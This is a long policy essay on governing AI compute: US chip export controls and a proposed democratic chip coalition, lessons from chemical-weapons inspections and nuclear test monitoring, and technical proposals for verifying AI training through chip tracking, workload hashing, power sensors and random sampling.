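The committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026, but reports of the vote conflict. The legislative history in wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act* lists a vote of 42 to 0, while Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported a voice vote. Supporters then tried to attach the bill to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) published the negotiated text of the defence bill on 8 December. The Chip Security Act was not yet law on 9 December, when The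 Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that the House's final version of the defence bill included it and that Congress was on track to pass the defence bill within days.

The same package also includes the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months, and the Match Act, which targets chipmaking equipment, including ASML's. Nvidia helped defeat an earlier measure in 2025, with White House support, but had less success this time after senators questioned its chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips that had reached China. Nvidia is the leading chip company and has mostly fought these controls, which does not fit the idea that they are a cartel for its benefit. AI developers have more to gain, because the controls hold back their Chinese competitors.

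### A coalition of democracies

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposes expanding export controls into a coalition of democracies in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Members would freely share chips and chipmaking equipment with one another and deny them to adversaries. The coalition would start with countries that already share its values and gradually admit others willing to meet its standards. Amodei hopes that the whole world will eventually join. Until then, the advantages of membership and the disadvantages of exclusion should steadily grow.

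Amodei's security argument is that if a data centre can soon hold the equivalent of a country of geniuses, a government could assign millions of them to strategy, drones and weapons research. He compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War. He also fears that AI could make dictatorship permanent, because machines would carry out surveillance and repression that human officials might refuse to carry out. If he is right, selling chips to an authoritarian rival is like selling it the means to win a war, and democracies would be foolish to decide the matter by commercial habit.

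Members would also commit to coordinating mandatory safety tests for powerful models, sharing economic benefits and rejecting AI-powered repression. A coalition that kept these commitments would restrict its own leading companies as well as its rivals, and would give countries without chip factories a form of guaranteed access.

It would still be a club of suppliers that pressured everyone else by refusing them chips. The proposal does not say who would judge whether an applicant meets the standards or where a rejected applicant could appeal. Each member would keep full authority over its own affairs, so the promise to share chips would depend on the governments that control the supply, above all the United States. Washington could refuse a licence and leave a member short of chips even if it had kept its commitments, much as it left India short of nuclear fuel.

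Amodei also has an interest in the outcome. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, and the proposal would deny them chips. This does not make the argument wrong, and Anthropic gave up revenue when it stopped serving Chinese-controlled companies in 2025. But it does make the coalition's rules on admission and appeal more important. (Amodei's later plan for pacing AI development is a separate proposal.)

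CoCom's history suggests that such a club can open up to former rivals over time. Hungary came off its list of restricted destinations in 1992 after setting up its own controls, and Russia helped found Wassenaar four years later. Both changes, however, came after the Soviet bloc had collapsed. Russia later used its veto in Wassenaar, which gives a new coalition a reason to admit former rivals slowly or without a full vote.

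The disagreement depends largely on how decisive powerful AI will be and how soon it will arrive. If a lead of a few years would settle the balance of power, the harm to excluded countries may be justified to keep that lead with democracies. If AI spreads more the way electricity or computing did, a coalition would mainly slow other countries' development and collect rents for its members. Denial also has a drawback on Amodei's own premises, because a government that expects to be permanently excluded has little reason to let the coalition's inspectors into its data centres.

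### How China and others responded

China has condemned the controls from the start. Chow (2026) reports in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that in July 2026 China's embassy in Washington said the United States should stop "blocking and hobbling Chinese companies". The embassy's spokesman argued that markets and companies' own choices had created global supply chains and that arbitrary disruption served nobody. China does not follow this principle itself. In 2023 it began to license exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. In October 2025 it announced rare-earth controls that, much like the American rules, would have covered some goods made abroad with Chinese materials. It suspended them a month later in a truce with Washington.

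China has also pushed its companies towards domestic chips. In 2025 officials discouraged them from buying the weaker models that Nvidia was still allowed to sell, and told state-funded data centres to use Chinese chips. Huawei has gained most, and Cambricon, a smaller designer, has also grown quickly.

The American controls probably sped up China's effort to build its own chip industry, but they did not start it. Beijing set up a large state fund for the industry in 2014, eight years before the first AI chip rules. The controls gave Huawei many customers who could not rely on the better foreign product, which subsidies could not easily have done. But the restrictions on chipmaking equipment also made it harder for Huawei to produce enough chips. So far, exclusion has created a serious supplier inside China but hardly any alternative for buyers elsewhere, because Huawei still produces far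 less than Nvidia.

The United States has tried to deter the use of Chinese AI chips. In May 2025 BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world risked breaking American export controls because, it said, the chips were probably made with American technology. China called this bullying. A refusal to sell leaves buyers free to look elsewhere, but this warning also discourages them from using the alternative, which is much closer to how a cartel treats a new competitor.

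Countries between the two powers have mostly bargained. The Gulf states offered investment and got chips. After the November 2026 rule, Singapore's government said it did not condone companies that used their association with Singapore to evade other countries' laws (Ang 2026, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*). It is now reviewing the details with American officials. None of the five newly listed countries makes advanced AI chips, and Huawei is short of supply even for Chinese customers, so these countries have little choice for now but to apply for the licences.

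## Chemical weapons inspections and nuclear test monitoring

The Chemical Weapons Convention and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty set the same rules for all their members. The earlier Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, divides its members into two classes, and the exporters' clubs set terms for buyers who have no vote in them. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, all members give up the same weapons and open their factories to the same inspectors. Under the test-ban treaty, sensors around the world monitor for nuclear explosions, and every country that has signed is entitled to the data.

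### Inspecting private factories

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in April 1997 and now has more than 190 members. They must destroy any chemical weapons they have and never make more. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, checks that they comply.

Its inspectors have to visit private companies because many ingredients of chemical weapons are ordinary industrial goods. The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study for the US Congress, gives the example of thiodiglycol, a solvent in ballpoint ink that a chemist can turn into mustard agent in one step. The negotiators therefore sorted chemicals into three lists, called schedules, and added a fourth group for most other organic chemicals. The rules are strictest for chemicals that are only a few steps from a weapon and have little industrial use.

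| Group | Examples | Companies declare yearly output above | Inspectors may visit above | Notice of a visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, mustard agent | 100 g | 10 kg | 24 hours |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol | 1 kg to 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 10 kg to 10 tonnes | 48 hours |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 120 hours |
| Other organic chemicals | Thousands of ordinary products | 200 tonnes, or 30 if they contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes | 120 hours |

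Companies send their declarations to their own government, which passes them to the OPCW. In *Chemical Weapons Convention*, the record of an April 1997 U.S. Senate hearing, William Reinsch of the Commerce Department estimated that about 2,000 American sites would have to file. More than 90 per cent of them would need only a three-page form giving the site's location and rough output. The Office of Technology Assessment had warned that reporting would burden small firms more in proportion to their size, but the short form probably spared many of them much of that work.

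Inspectors then visit some of the declared sites to check the figures and make sure that nobody is producing Schedule 1 chemicals there. For Schedule 3 and other organic chemicals combined, the treaty limits the number of inspections a country can receive each year to three plus 5 per cent of its declared sites, up to a total of 20. A country with 40 such sites could receive five inspections, or one for every eight sites. The United States, with roughly 1,800, could receive 20, or one for every 90. The same rule applies to every country, but like the IAEA's cap on inspection days, it is less strict for a large industry.

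### Protecting the recipe

A chemical company's most valuable secrets are often the temperatures, catalysts and steps it uses, which a trained visitor might work out by walking through the plant. Under "managed access", the host and the inspectors agree on how to check compliance without showing the inspectors everything. Staff may cover equipment, put away papers and log off computers. They may also let inspectors pick a few rooms at random instead of entering every room, and limit sample analysis to checking whether a listed chemical is present. A host that withholds something must make every reasonable effort to prove its compliance in another way.

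Kathleen Bailey of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American weapons laboratory, told the senators that this would not work. In a mock inspection of a rocket propellant plant, she and her colleagues analysed samples taken outside the building and learned what was in the propellant and much about how it was made, all of which was classified. She said a spy could also hide a sampling device in a ballpoint pen. Reinsch replied that escorts had procedures for controlling the inspectors' instruments and that officials would plan access with each company beforehand.

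His answer deals better with an honest inspector than with a spy. The Office of Technology Assessment had a stronger answer, that spies have so many other ways into a company that inspections may add little to the danger. No major theft of trade secrets by an OPCW inspector is publicly known.

Congress still wanted more protection, at least for government secrets. A 1998 law lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security, and bars inspectors from sending samples to laboratories abroad. The treaty gives members neither right, so the United States, one of the world's largest chemical producers, made an exception for itself to rules that were supposed to apply equally to every member.

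### The inspection nobody has requested

Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention formally allows any member, however small, to demand a "challenge inspection" of any place in another member's territory, including undeclared sites and military bases. The accused government cannot refuse, and the inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it as frivolous or abusive. The host must give inspectors access for the sole purpose of establishing the relevant facts, but may protect sensitive installations.

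No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's nearly 30 years. The United States accused Iran of violations for years without requesting one. In April 2018, the United States, Britain and France bombed three sites in Syria after a chemical attack on the town of Douma. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested an inspection instead. OPCW investigators were already on their way to Douma under a separate mandate, but the three countries could still have requested an inspection of the buildings they suspected.

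Governments are understandably hesitant to demand an inspection. The accuser would probably have to reveal some of its intelligence, and an inspection that found nothing would in effect clear the suspect. The suspect could also demand an inspection in return. The threat of inspection may still deter some cheating, but if even the most powerful members are reluctant to use this right, it is unlikely to help a small member much.

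### Why the chemical industry supported the treaty

Some American chemical companies successfully lobbied the Senate not to ratify the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of chemical weapons. Public anger over napalm and the herbicide Agent Orange during the Vietnam War changed their minds about such agreements.

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose members owned more than 90 per cent of American chemical production capacity, began supporting a chemical weapons ban in 1978. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, its members no longer made chemical weapons and so had no sales to lose, while opposing a ban would have looked terrible. They also preferred helping to write the rules to living with someone else's. FAS's *Industry, business support CWC*, a White House fact sheet, describes how they advised the negotiators on inspection procedures and tested those procedures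 in seven full trial inspections.

In June 1991 the association and its foreign counterparts asked for more inspection. The draft treaty concentrated on plants that made dual-use chemicals, and most of those plants were in Western countries. The companies wanted random inspections of any plant in the world that could make a chemical weapon or its ingredients. This would have closed a loophole that let governments make weapons in ordinary factories, and it would have spread the burden of inspection to the companies' competitors. The negotiators accepted part of the proposal. Some developing countries resisted because they thought it would hurt their young chemical industries, and the American government became concerned about its own military sites.

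This arrangement was far from a cartel. The incumbents did help write rules that suited them and also covered newcomers, but they accepted inspection themselves, and the treaty gave them no power to stop a newcomer from opening a plant.

Some opponents suspected a simpler, commercial motive. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* suggested that the industry might be hoping to sell more dangerous chemicals to countries like Iran. Fred Webber, the association's president, told the Senate that he was "outraged" by such remarks and that the industry had always backed strict export controls. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that looser controls on trade among members would give the industry a strong incentive to support the treaty, so a commercial motive is plausible, though it need not have involved Iran.

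### The biological protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, has never had inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining it. In 1995 members began negotiating a protocol to add declarations, visits to randomly chosen sites and investigations of suspected violations. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, and the talks collapsed. Donald Mahley, the chief American negotiator, said the protocol would not catch cheats and would put biodefence work and confidential business information at risk.

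The American drug makers' trade association had supported the chemical treaty. For biological weapons, it was willing to accept investigations of suspected violations but opposed routine visits. A drug company's most valuable secret may be a living strain, which an inspector could carry away on a swab. Output thresholds would not have helped much, because the contents of a small vial can grow into a dangerous quantity within weeks, so inspectors would have learned fairly little even with extensive access.

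Commercial secrecy was probably one serious obstacle among several, though it is hard to say how much it contributed to the protocol's failure. The United States also had its own biodefence projects to protect and feared that the protocol would weaken its export controls. European countries had large drug companies too, but their governments were ready to accept the draft. Stealing an AI model is more like stealing a microbial strain than a chemical process, because a thief who copies the model's weights has the product.

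### Pressure to join, and the Australia Group

The Chemical Weapons Convention limits its members' trade with non-members. Members may sell Schedule 1 chemicals only to one another. For the convention's first three years, they could sell Schedule 2 chemicals to non-members that certified a peaceful use, but they have been barred from doing so since April 2000. They may still sell Schedule 3 chemicals to non-members that provide a certificate.

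The United States felt this pressure itself in early 1997, when the treaty was about to take effect without it. President Clinton (1997), in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, warned that American companies could lose hundreds of millions of dollars in sales. The Chemical Manufacturers Association estimated that $500 million to $600 million a year in two-way trade was at risk. That was small for an industry that exported more than $60 billion, but enough to be a useful argument. The Senate approved the treaty five days before it took effect.

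Membership in the Chemical Weapons Convention grew from 87 countries in 1997 to 145 in 2002. The convention's restrictions on trade with non-members were only one of the reasons, and they did not persuade Egypt or North Korea to join. But a country can escape the restrictions by accepting the same obligations as every other member. Existing members do not vote on whether to admit it, whereas members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group do vote on new applicants.

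Treaty members did not get completely free trade in return, though. Exporting countries had formed the Australia Group in 1985, after Iraq attacked Iran with chemical weapons made partly from Western supplies. This supplier club now has more than 40 members, which share control lists and consult over refused sales, much as the nuclear exporters do.

Article XI of the treaty bars members from keeping restrictions on one another's peaceful chemical trade that are incompatible with their obligations. In August 1992 Australia told the negotiators, on the group's behalf, that its members would review their controls with the aim of removing them for countries that fully complied. Iran, Cuba, Pakistan and others took this as a promise and objected when the controls stayed. Reinsch told the Senate in 1997 that the United States would not have to relax its controls on Iran or Libya even if they ratified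 the treaty. According to a document published by the Acronym Institute, the Senate approved the treaty on the condition that the president certify that nothing in it obliged the United States to weaken its controls.

Reinsch defended the Australia Group's controls by arguing that the treaty also forbids members to help anyone make chemical weapons, and that the controls are aimed at suspicious buyers rather than at any country's economic development. That is reasonable, since a government with good evidence against a buyer should not have to wait for an inspector. But the exporters alone decide who is suspicious, so passing every OPCW inspection does not guarantee that a buyer will be supplied, just as passing the IAEA's inspections does not. India, which had also criticised the controls, joined the group in 2018. China has kept India out of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, but it could not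 block India from joining the Australia Group because it is not a member.

### The removal of José Bustani

Each OPCW member has one vote, and none has a veto. As a rule, 16 of the 41 seats on the Executive Council go to the countries with the largest chemical industries in their regions, so the major producers have secure seats but not a majority. Members' dues, however, depend largely on their wealth, and in 2002 the United States paid 22 per cent of the budget.

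The OPCW's first Director-General was José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat. In May 2000 the members renewed his appointment by acclamation, a year early, for a term running until May 2005. In January 2002 American officials asked Brazil to recall him, and in February they asked him to resign, but he refused. In March a motion of no confidence won 17 of the 28 votes it needed in the Executive Council, with five against and 18 abstentions.

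The United States then asked for a special session of all the members. On 22 April 2002 they dismissed Bustani by 48 votes to seven, with 43 abstentions. Belarus, Brazil, China, Cuba, Iran, Mexico and Russia voted against (Brugger 2002, *Chemical Weapons Convention Chief Removed at U.S. Initiative*).

The voting rules helped the United States. The Executive Council needs two thirds of all its members, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. The full conference needs only two thirds of those who vote yes or no. The 48 votes in favour were 87 per cent of the 55 cast but only a third of the OPCW's 145 members, and under the Council's rule the motion would have needed 97. The OPCW's *Information Relevant to Item 3 of the Provisional Agenda* (2002) includes a letter in which Bustani had warned foreign ministers about this three weeks earlier. A government that wanted neither to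 offend Washington nor to vote against Bustani could abstain, but this helped to remove him.

The United States argued that Bustani had managed the OPCW badly. Mahley (2002), who had rejected the biological protocol the year before, accused him in *Statement for Special Conference of States Parties* of overspending, failing to give the Executive Council reliable financial information and treating it with disdain. The State Department said the OPCW was carrying out only 55 per cent of its planned inspections that year. On 5 April Bustani had circulated a letter to foreign ministers about his independence from the big contributors. Mahley said that on the same day Bustani had privately offered to give his deputy's job to an American of Washington's choice if that would make the session unnecessary. Bustani did not respond to this claim in his speech to the session. If Mahley described the offer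 fairly, Bustani was willing to bargain away some of the independence he was defending.

Bustani blamed the cuts in inspections on a lack of money. He wrote that the United States had imposed an inadequate budget for 2001 and still owed 1.6 million euros. External auditors had found no mismanagement, and the OPCW's chief financial officers had all been Americans nominated by their government. He had offered to submit to an independent inquiry, but the United States declined. In the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General at the Special Session* (2002), he said that his real offence was treating members equally, by insisting on the same access for inspectors in every country and refusing to give one member, which he did not name, a copy of every inspection report.

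Iraq was probably part of the reason too. Bustani was trying to bring it into the treaty, which would have sent his inspectors to Baghdad while the United States was making its case for war. Honest inspectors would have found no chemical weapons, because Iraq had destroyed them in the early 1990s. John Bolton was the under secretary of state in charge of the campaign to remove Bustani. His former deputy Avis Bohlen said in an Associated Press investigation, printed in the Sun Journal in 2005, that Bolton decided Bustani had to go because of his effort to bring Iraq into the treaty. Bolton had said in 2003 that Iraq was completely irrelevant to Bustani's responsibilities. Bohlen and another retired American official disagreed, although both thought Bustani should have consulted Washington. It is quite believable both that the complaints about Bustani's management were sincere and that Iraq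 settled the matter.

An OPCW official told Brugger that the United States had implicitly threatened to withhold the rest of its dues if Bustani stayed. About six million euros were outstanding. Bustani asked the delegates whether the OPCW's independence was "this cheap". An even split would have required less than 42,000 euros from each of the other 144 members, but they had no arrangement for covering a missing contribution, and many had reason to fear that the inspectorate would collapse.

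Bustani appealed to the International Labour Organization's Administrative Tribunal, which hears employment disputes for many international bodies. The OPCW argued that his dismissal was a political decision and therefore outside the tribunal's authority. The tribunal rejected this in *Judgment No. 2232*, delivered in July 2003, holding that ending an official's appointment early is an administrative act even if the motives are political. The judges called the stated reasons for dismissing him "extremely vague". They reasoned that a fixed term protects the head of an organisation from pressure, and that letting members end it whenever they liked would be "an unacceptable violation" of the principles on which such organisations work. Members could dismiss a director only for grave misconduct and after a fair hearing before an independent body.

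The tribunal set the dismissal aside and awarded Bustani his salary for the rest of his term, plus 50,000 euros in damages. He had not asked for his job back. The OPCW already had a new head, Rogelio Pfirter of Argentina, whose appointment the State Department had welcomed a year earlier (Arms Control Association, 2002).

In *Statement by Ambassador Donald A. Mahley*, given the day after the vote, Mahley (2002) compared the members to a company's shareholders and said that the director serves "at their pleasure". He may not have meant that members' influence depended on how much they paid, as shareholders' votes depend on their stake, but this is what had happened, even though each OPCW member is supposed to have one vote whatever it pays.

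Bustani's fixed term failed to protect him because no one could enforce it in time. A compute agency could require a vote of two thirds of all members to dismiss its head, and an independent ruling before the dismissal took effect. Threats to withhold funding are harder to guard against. A low cap on any one member's share of the budget would make them less effective, but the other members would have to pay more or accept fewer inspections. A reserve fund that could replace the largest contribution for a year or two would at least give them time to refuse the threatening member's demands.

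### A network that shares what it hears

The test-ban treaty's agency, the CTBTO, has fewer decisions to make, so a strong member has less to gain by controlling it. The Vienna-based agency runs a monitoring network that will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories when complete. By November 2025 it had certified 307 of these 337 facilities, according to Scoop's *Namibia To Host CTBTO's Integrated Field Exercise In 2026*.

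| Method | What the stations detect | Planned stations |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic | Shock waves in the ground | 170 |
| Hydroacoustic | Sound waves in the oceans | 11 |
| Infrasound | Very low sound waves in the air | 60 |
| Radionuclide | Radioactive particles, and at some stations gases | 80 |

The first three methods show where and when something exploded. Only the last can give direct evidence that the explosion was nuclear, and the wind may take days or weeks to carry that evidence to a station.

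The stations send their readings to a data centre in Vienna. All signatories can have the raw data as well as the centre's analysis (CTBTO, 2026). Within hours of a suspected test, they receive its time, place, depth and magnitude. With the raw data, a government that distrusts the centre can have its own scientists repeat the analysis.

The network has detected all six of North Korea's declared tests. Part of the analysis is simple enough to repeat by hand. For explosions in hard rock, seismologists often use a formula close to

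m = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y,

where *m* is the seismic magnitude and *Y* is the yield in thousands of tonnes (kilotons) of TNT. The first test, in October 2006, had a magnitude of about 4.1. Subtracting 4.45 and dividing by 0.75 gives −0.47, and 10 to that power is about a third of a kiloton. The last, in September 2017, measured about 6.1, which gives roughly 160 kilotons. The true yields may well be higher, because the depth of the explosion and the type of rock also matter, but the difference between the two tests is unmistakable.

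In 2006, about two weeks after North Korea's test, a station in northern Canada detected traces of radioactive xenon, which confirmed the explosion was nuclear. In January 2016 North Korea announced that it had tested a hydrogen bomb. The seismic magnitude was only about 4.8, which suggests a yield of a few kilotons, or perhaps ten with a generous allowance for depth. Even governments without spy satellites could tell from the monitoring data that the announcement was probably exaggerated.

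Great powers also find it harder to control what is believed about an event when others have the data. In 1979 an American satellite detected a double flash over the South Atlantic that looked like a nuclear explosion. A White House panel decided that it probably was not one, and many scientists still disagree. Other countries had little data of their own to check this finding. In August 1997 American officials suspected a Russian nuclear test on the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya. Independent seismologists used data from several countries' stations to locate the event under the sea, about 130 km from the test site, and by November the CIA had accepted that it was not a nuclear test at the site.

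In February 2026 the United States accused China of conducting a small, secret nuclear test in June 2020. Robert Floyd, the head of the CTBTO, replied that its network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test explosion at the time. He said the network can detect explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, so a smaller one might have gone undetected. The data neither confirmed nor disproved the accusation, but other governments did not have to take either country's word for what the sensors had recorded.

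Seismic data from nuclear test monitoring is easy to share because it contains no trade secrets. A compute register would contain secrets, so its designers would have to decide how much of the data each member could see.

### Who decides that a country has cheated

The data centre reports what its instruments have recorded, but the treaty leaves member states to decide whether a country has broken the ban. This is partly because the evidence can be ambiguous, especially if no radioactive gas escapes. Governments also wanted to use their own intelligence, and few would let an official in Vienna make a finding that could lead to sanctions. The arrangement protects the agency, since no government needs to replace its head to avoid being found in violation, but it also lets governments ignore evidence against their allies.

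The OPCW went further in June 2018, when its members voted 82 to 24 to let it identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria, despite opposition from Russia, Syria's ally. This made it harder for a guilty government to use a technical report to avoid blame, but it also gave governments more reason to put political pressure on the inspectorate.

The test-ban treaty is not in force, 30 years after it opened for signature. IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026) recounts how the negotiating conference, which worked by consensus, failed to agree on the text in August 1996. India was the main objector. Supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which could adopt it by vote. But the treaty cannot take effect until 44 named countries with nuclear technology have ratified it, so each has a veto. It still lacks ratification by nine of them: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea,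 Pakistan, Russia and the United States. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

The rule exists because some nuclear powers did not want to be bound while India, Pakistan or Israel stayed free to test. Monitoring has gone ahead even though the treaty is not in force. The signatories pay for the network, which costs about 130 million dollars a year. Countries have tested on only ten occasions since 1996, compared with more than 2,000 tests in the five decades before. But the CTBTO cannot send inspectors to a suspected test site until the treaty is in force, so for now they can only practise. In November 2026 about 250 experts from more than 60 countries took part in an inspection exercise in Namibia, Kommersant reported.

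## Technical checks that reveal little and that no single party controls

A full record of what an AI company's chips have computed would be far more sensitive than a seismic reading, because it would include the company's code, its training data and the finished model. Inspectors could use the record to check compliance with almost any rule, but a rival who obtained it could copy the company's products. Engineers have therefore looked for ways to check such records without reading most of them, using equipment that no single government or company controls.

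*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four checks. Inspectors have to confirm that a developer did the computing it declared, that this computing followed the rules, that the declared data centres did nothing else, and that no large data centre is missing from the declaration. A cheat only has to get past one of these checks, so the system is about as strong as its weakest check.

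### Finding the chips

Sastry and colleagues explored the idea of an international chip registry, which would record who holds each advanced chip from the factory until its destruction. Owners would declare the chips they already have. Inspectors would visit to count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. Location verification could help between visits.

New chips are relatively easy to track because so few factories make them. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. All three took part in the DRAM cartel, so an inspectorate that tracked their output would have good reason not to share the figures.

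Chips already in use are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an Epoch AI count of 20.2 million AI chips, 15.7 million of which could be traced to a particular company. About 1.1 million of the rest were in China, and 3.4 million belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners. Satellites reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this search for hidden sites to be the first check to fail as the compute needed for dangerous models falls.

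Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips to searching for suspicious buildings. They warn that several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each could carry out a large training run together, so inspectors might have to monitor fairly small data centres. Doing so would make cheating harder, but it would also subject smaller companies to monitoring, and they can least afford the paperwork.

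### Checking what the chips have done

In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that regulators check a training run by repeating small parts of it. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, summarises the scheme, which works roughly like this:

1. During training, software on the chips occasionally saves a snapshot of the model's weights and records a hash of it. A hash is a short string computed from the data. It does not reveal the data, but it changes if anyone alters them.
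2. The developer later declares the code and data that it used.
3. Inspectors choose some chips at random and check their saved snapshots against the hashes.
4. They repeat the training between two snapshots on a computer that both sides trust. If they arrive close to the later snapshot, the declared training probably took place.

The match has to be approximate because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different chips. A developer might try to fake a record of training that never happened, and researchers are still working on tests to catch this.

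Inspectors can then add up the time. A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours available in 30 days. Suppose the inspectors can account for 7 million of them. If each chip manages 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of its rated speed for 16-bit arithmetic, the missing 200,000 hours could hide

200,000 × 3,600 × 4 × 10^14 ≈ 2.9 × 10^23 operations.

This is about 1/350 of a 10^26 threshold, though it is more than AlphaFold 2 needed. Small gaps also add up, since thirty such data centres would reach the threshold within a year if they could work together.

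Inspectors could fill the gaps by monitoring a data centre's cables. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose a device that would hash everything entering or leaving the data centre. Inspectors would receive only the hashes, and could later demand the data behind any of them for checking in a secure facility. A passive splitter in the optical fibre would give the developer a copy of whatever the inspectors receive, so the developer could confirm that it contained only hashes. The device would not prevent a secret computation, but it should make it very hard to get the results out of the building. It is still only a design, and Cankaya and colleagues think a demonstration model would cost about as much as a few months' work by a small team of engineers.

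Scher and Thiergart favour the cruder method of connecting a group of, say, 128 chips closely to one another but giving the group only a slow link to the outside. The link could carry text to and from users, but not the far larger flows of data that thousands of chips exchange when they train a model together. Inspectors would learn almost nothing about the work, and a cap could restrict training without restricting sales. But developers are learning to train with less communication between chips. Ansari reports that start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections.

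*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests a power sensor on a single Nvidia H200. Kimpson clamped a probe to the chip's power supply and recorded 23.4 hours of current. A detector learned the patterns of permitted use (serving users or sitting idle) and flagged anything different. It flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second stretches that contained training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways. When it ran continuously, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary work, usually within about three seconds.

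The detector also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. A single alarm gives only a rough estimate, but at that rate a data centre with 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. The test model was tiny, with 168 million parameters. If the operator tampers with the recording of permitted work, the detector can miss training without any sign of a fault. Kimpson also describes two other 2026 tests, whose detectors learned from examples of forbidden work. They reached 97 and 98 per cent accuracy, but one of them caught only 43 per cent of training disguised in an unfamiliar way.

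Recognising training is also easier than measuring the amount of computing. A chip's energy use per operation varies with how it does the work, and Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) conclude in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that power readings alone only weakly limit hidden computing. Repeating the declared work under the same conditions greatly reduces the uncertainty.

Staff can report violations without any new technology. Insiders exposed both the Toshiba-Kongsberg sales and the DRAM cartel, and a large secret training run would need many skilled people. Baker and colleagues recommend whistle-blower programmes and interviews but say it is unclear how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Both would presumably work less well where the state itself was cheating and could punish informers.

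### Why 300 racks can be enough

Inspectors can learn a lot from a small random sample. Suppose that 1 per cent of the racks (cabinets of servers) in a large data centre break a rule, and that an inspector who checks one of those racks will notice. Each random choice has a 99 per cent chance of landing on a clean rack. The chance that 300 choices find at least one offender is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.951,

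or about 95 per cent.

The size of the data centre hardly affects this result. If it has 30,000 racks, the inspectors have seen only 1 per cent of the company's work. The number of racks they need to check depends mainly on how widespread the violation is. To have the same chance of finding a violation that affects one rack in 1,000, they would have to check about 3,000 racks. Sampling is therefore good at catching a large training run, which needs thousands of chips, but bad at catching someone who runs one stolen copy of a model.

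Regular visits can deter cheating with even smaller samples. In the cartel example in the first section, a 15 per cent chance of detection in each period was enough to sustain the agreement. If 1 per cent of racks broke the rule, inspectors could reach that chance by checking 17 racks per period. If the cheater kept much of its lead after discovery and went on earning 8 instead of 4, the chance would have to be about 44 per cent, and inspectors would need to check 59 racks per period.

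Neither side can be trusted to choose the racks. A developer hiding a violation would steer inspectors away from it, and dishonest inspectors would choose the racks running the newest research. The two sides can instead choose them at random. Each picks a secret number and sends the other a hash of it. Then both reveal their numbers and combine them to determine which racks are inspected. Neither can change its number after seeing the other's, because the new number wouldn't match the hash it sent.

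### Releasing only the answer

Even 1 per cent of a company's work might contain its best idea. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, therefore proposes that the parties build and guard a neutral data centre together. The developer would bring the data behind its hashes, and the inspectors would bring tests, which they could keep secret so that nobody could prepare for them. The computers would run the tests and release only the results.

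In the version Baker and colleagues describe, the inspectors' side supplies and guards the computers so that it can trust the results, and the developer's side controls what leaves the building. A pass or fail is one bit, while a model with a trillion 16-bit weights takes up 16 trillion bits, so nobody could smuggle the model out in the test results. Well-chosen tests could still reveal something about how a model works, so the developer would want to limit their number and type.

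The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has tried this on a small scale. It ran a pilot of confidential evaluations with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. The pilot relied on confidential computing, a feature of some existing chips that keeps data secret even from the machine's owner. Confidential computing is probably not secure enough against a determined government. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of confidential computing and related security hardware.

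Both sides also need to trust the monitoring equipment. They could agree on a simple, published design, watch each other make it and take random samples apart. For blocs that cannot cooperate even this far, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that each device contain two security processors, one from each bloc, and lock if their outputs differ. A back door in one processor would then achieve nothing by itself. Other countries could trust the device too, provided they believed that the two blocs would not collude, which is a lot to ask of anyone who fears that the two will form a cartel.

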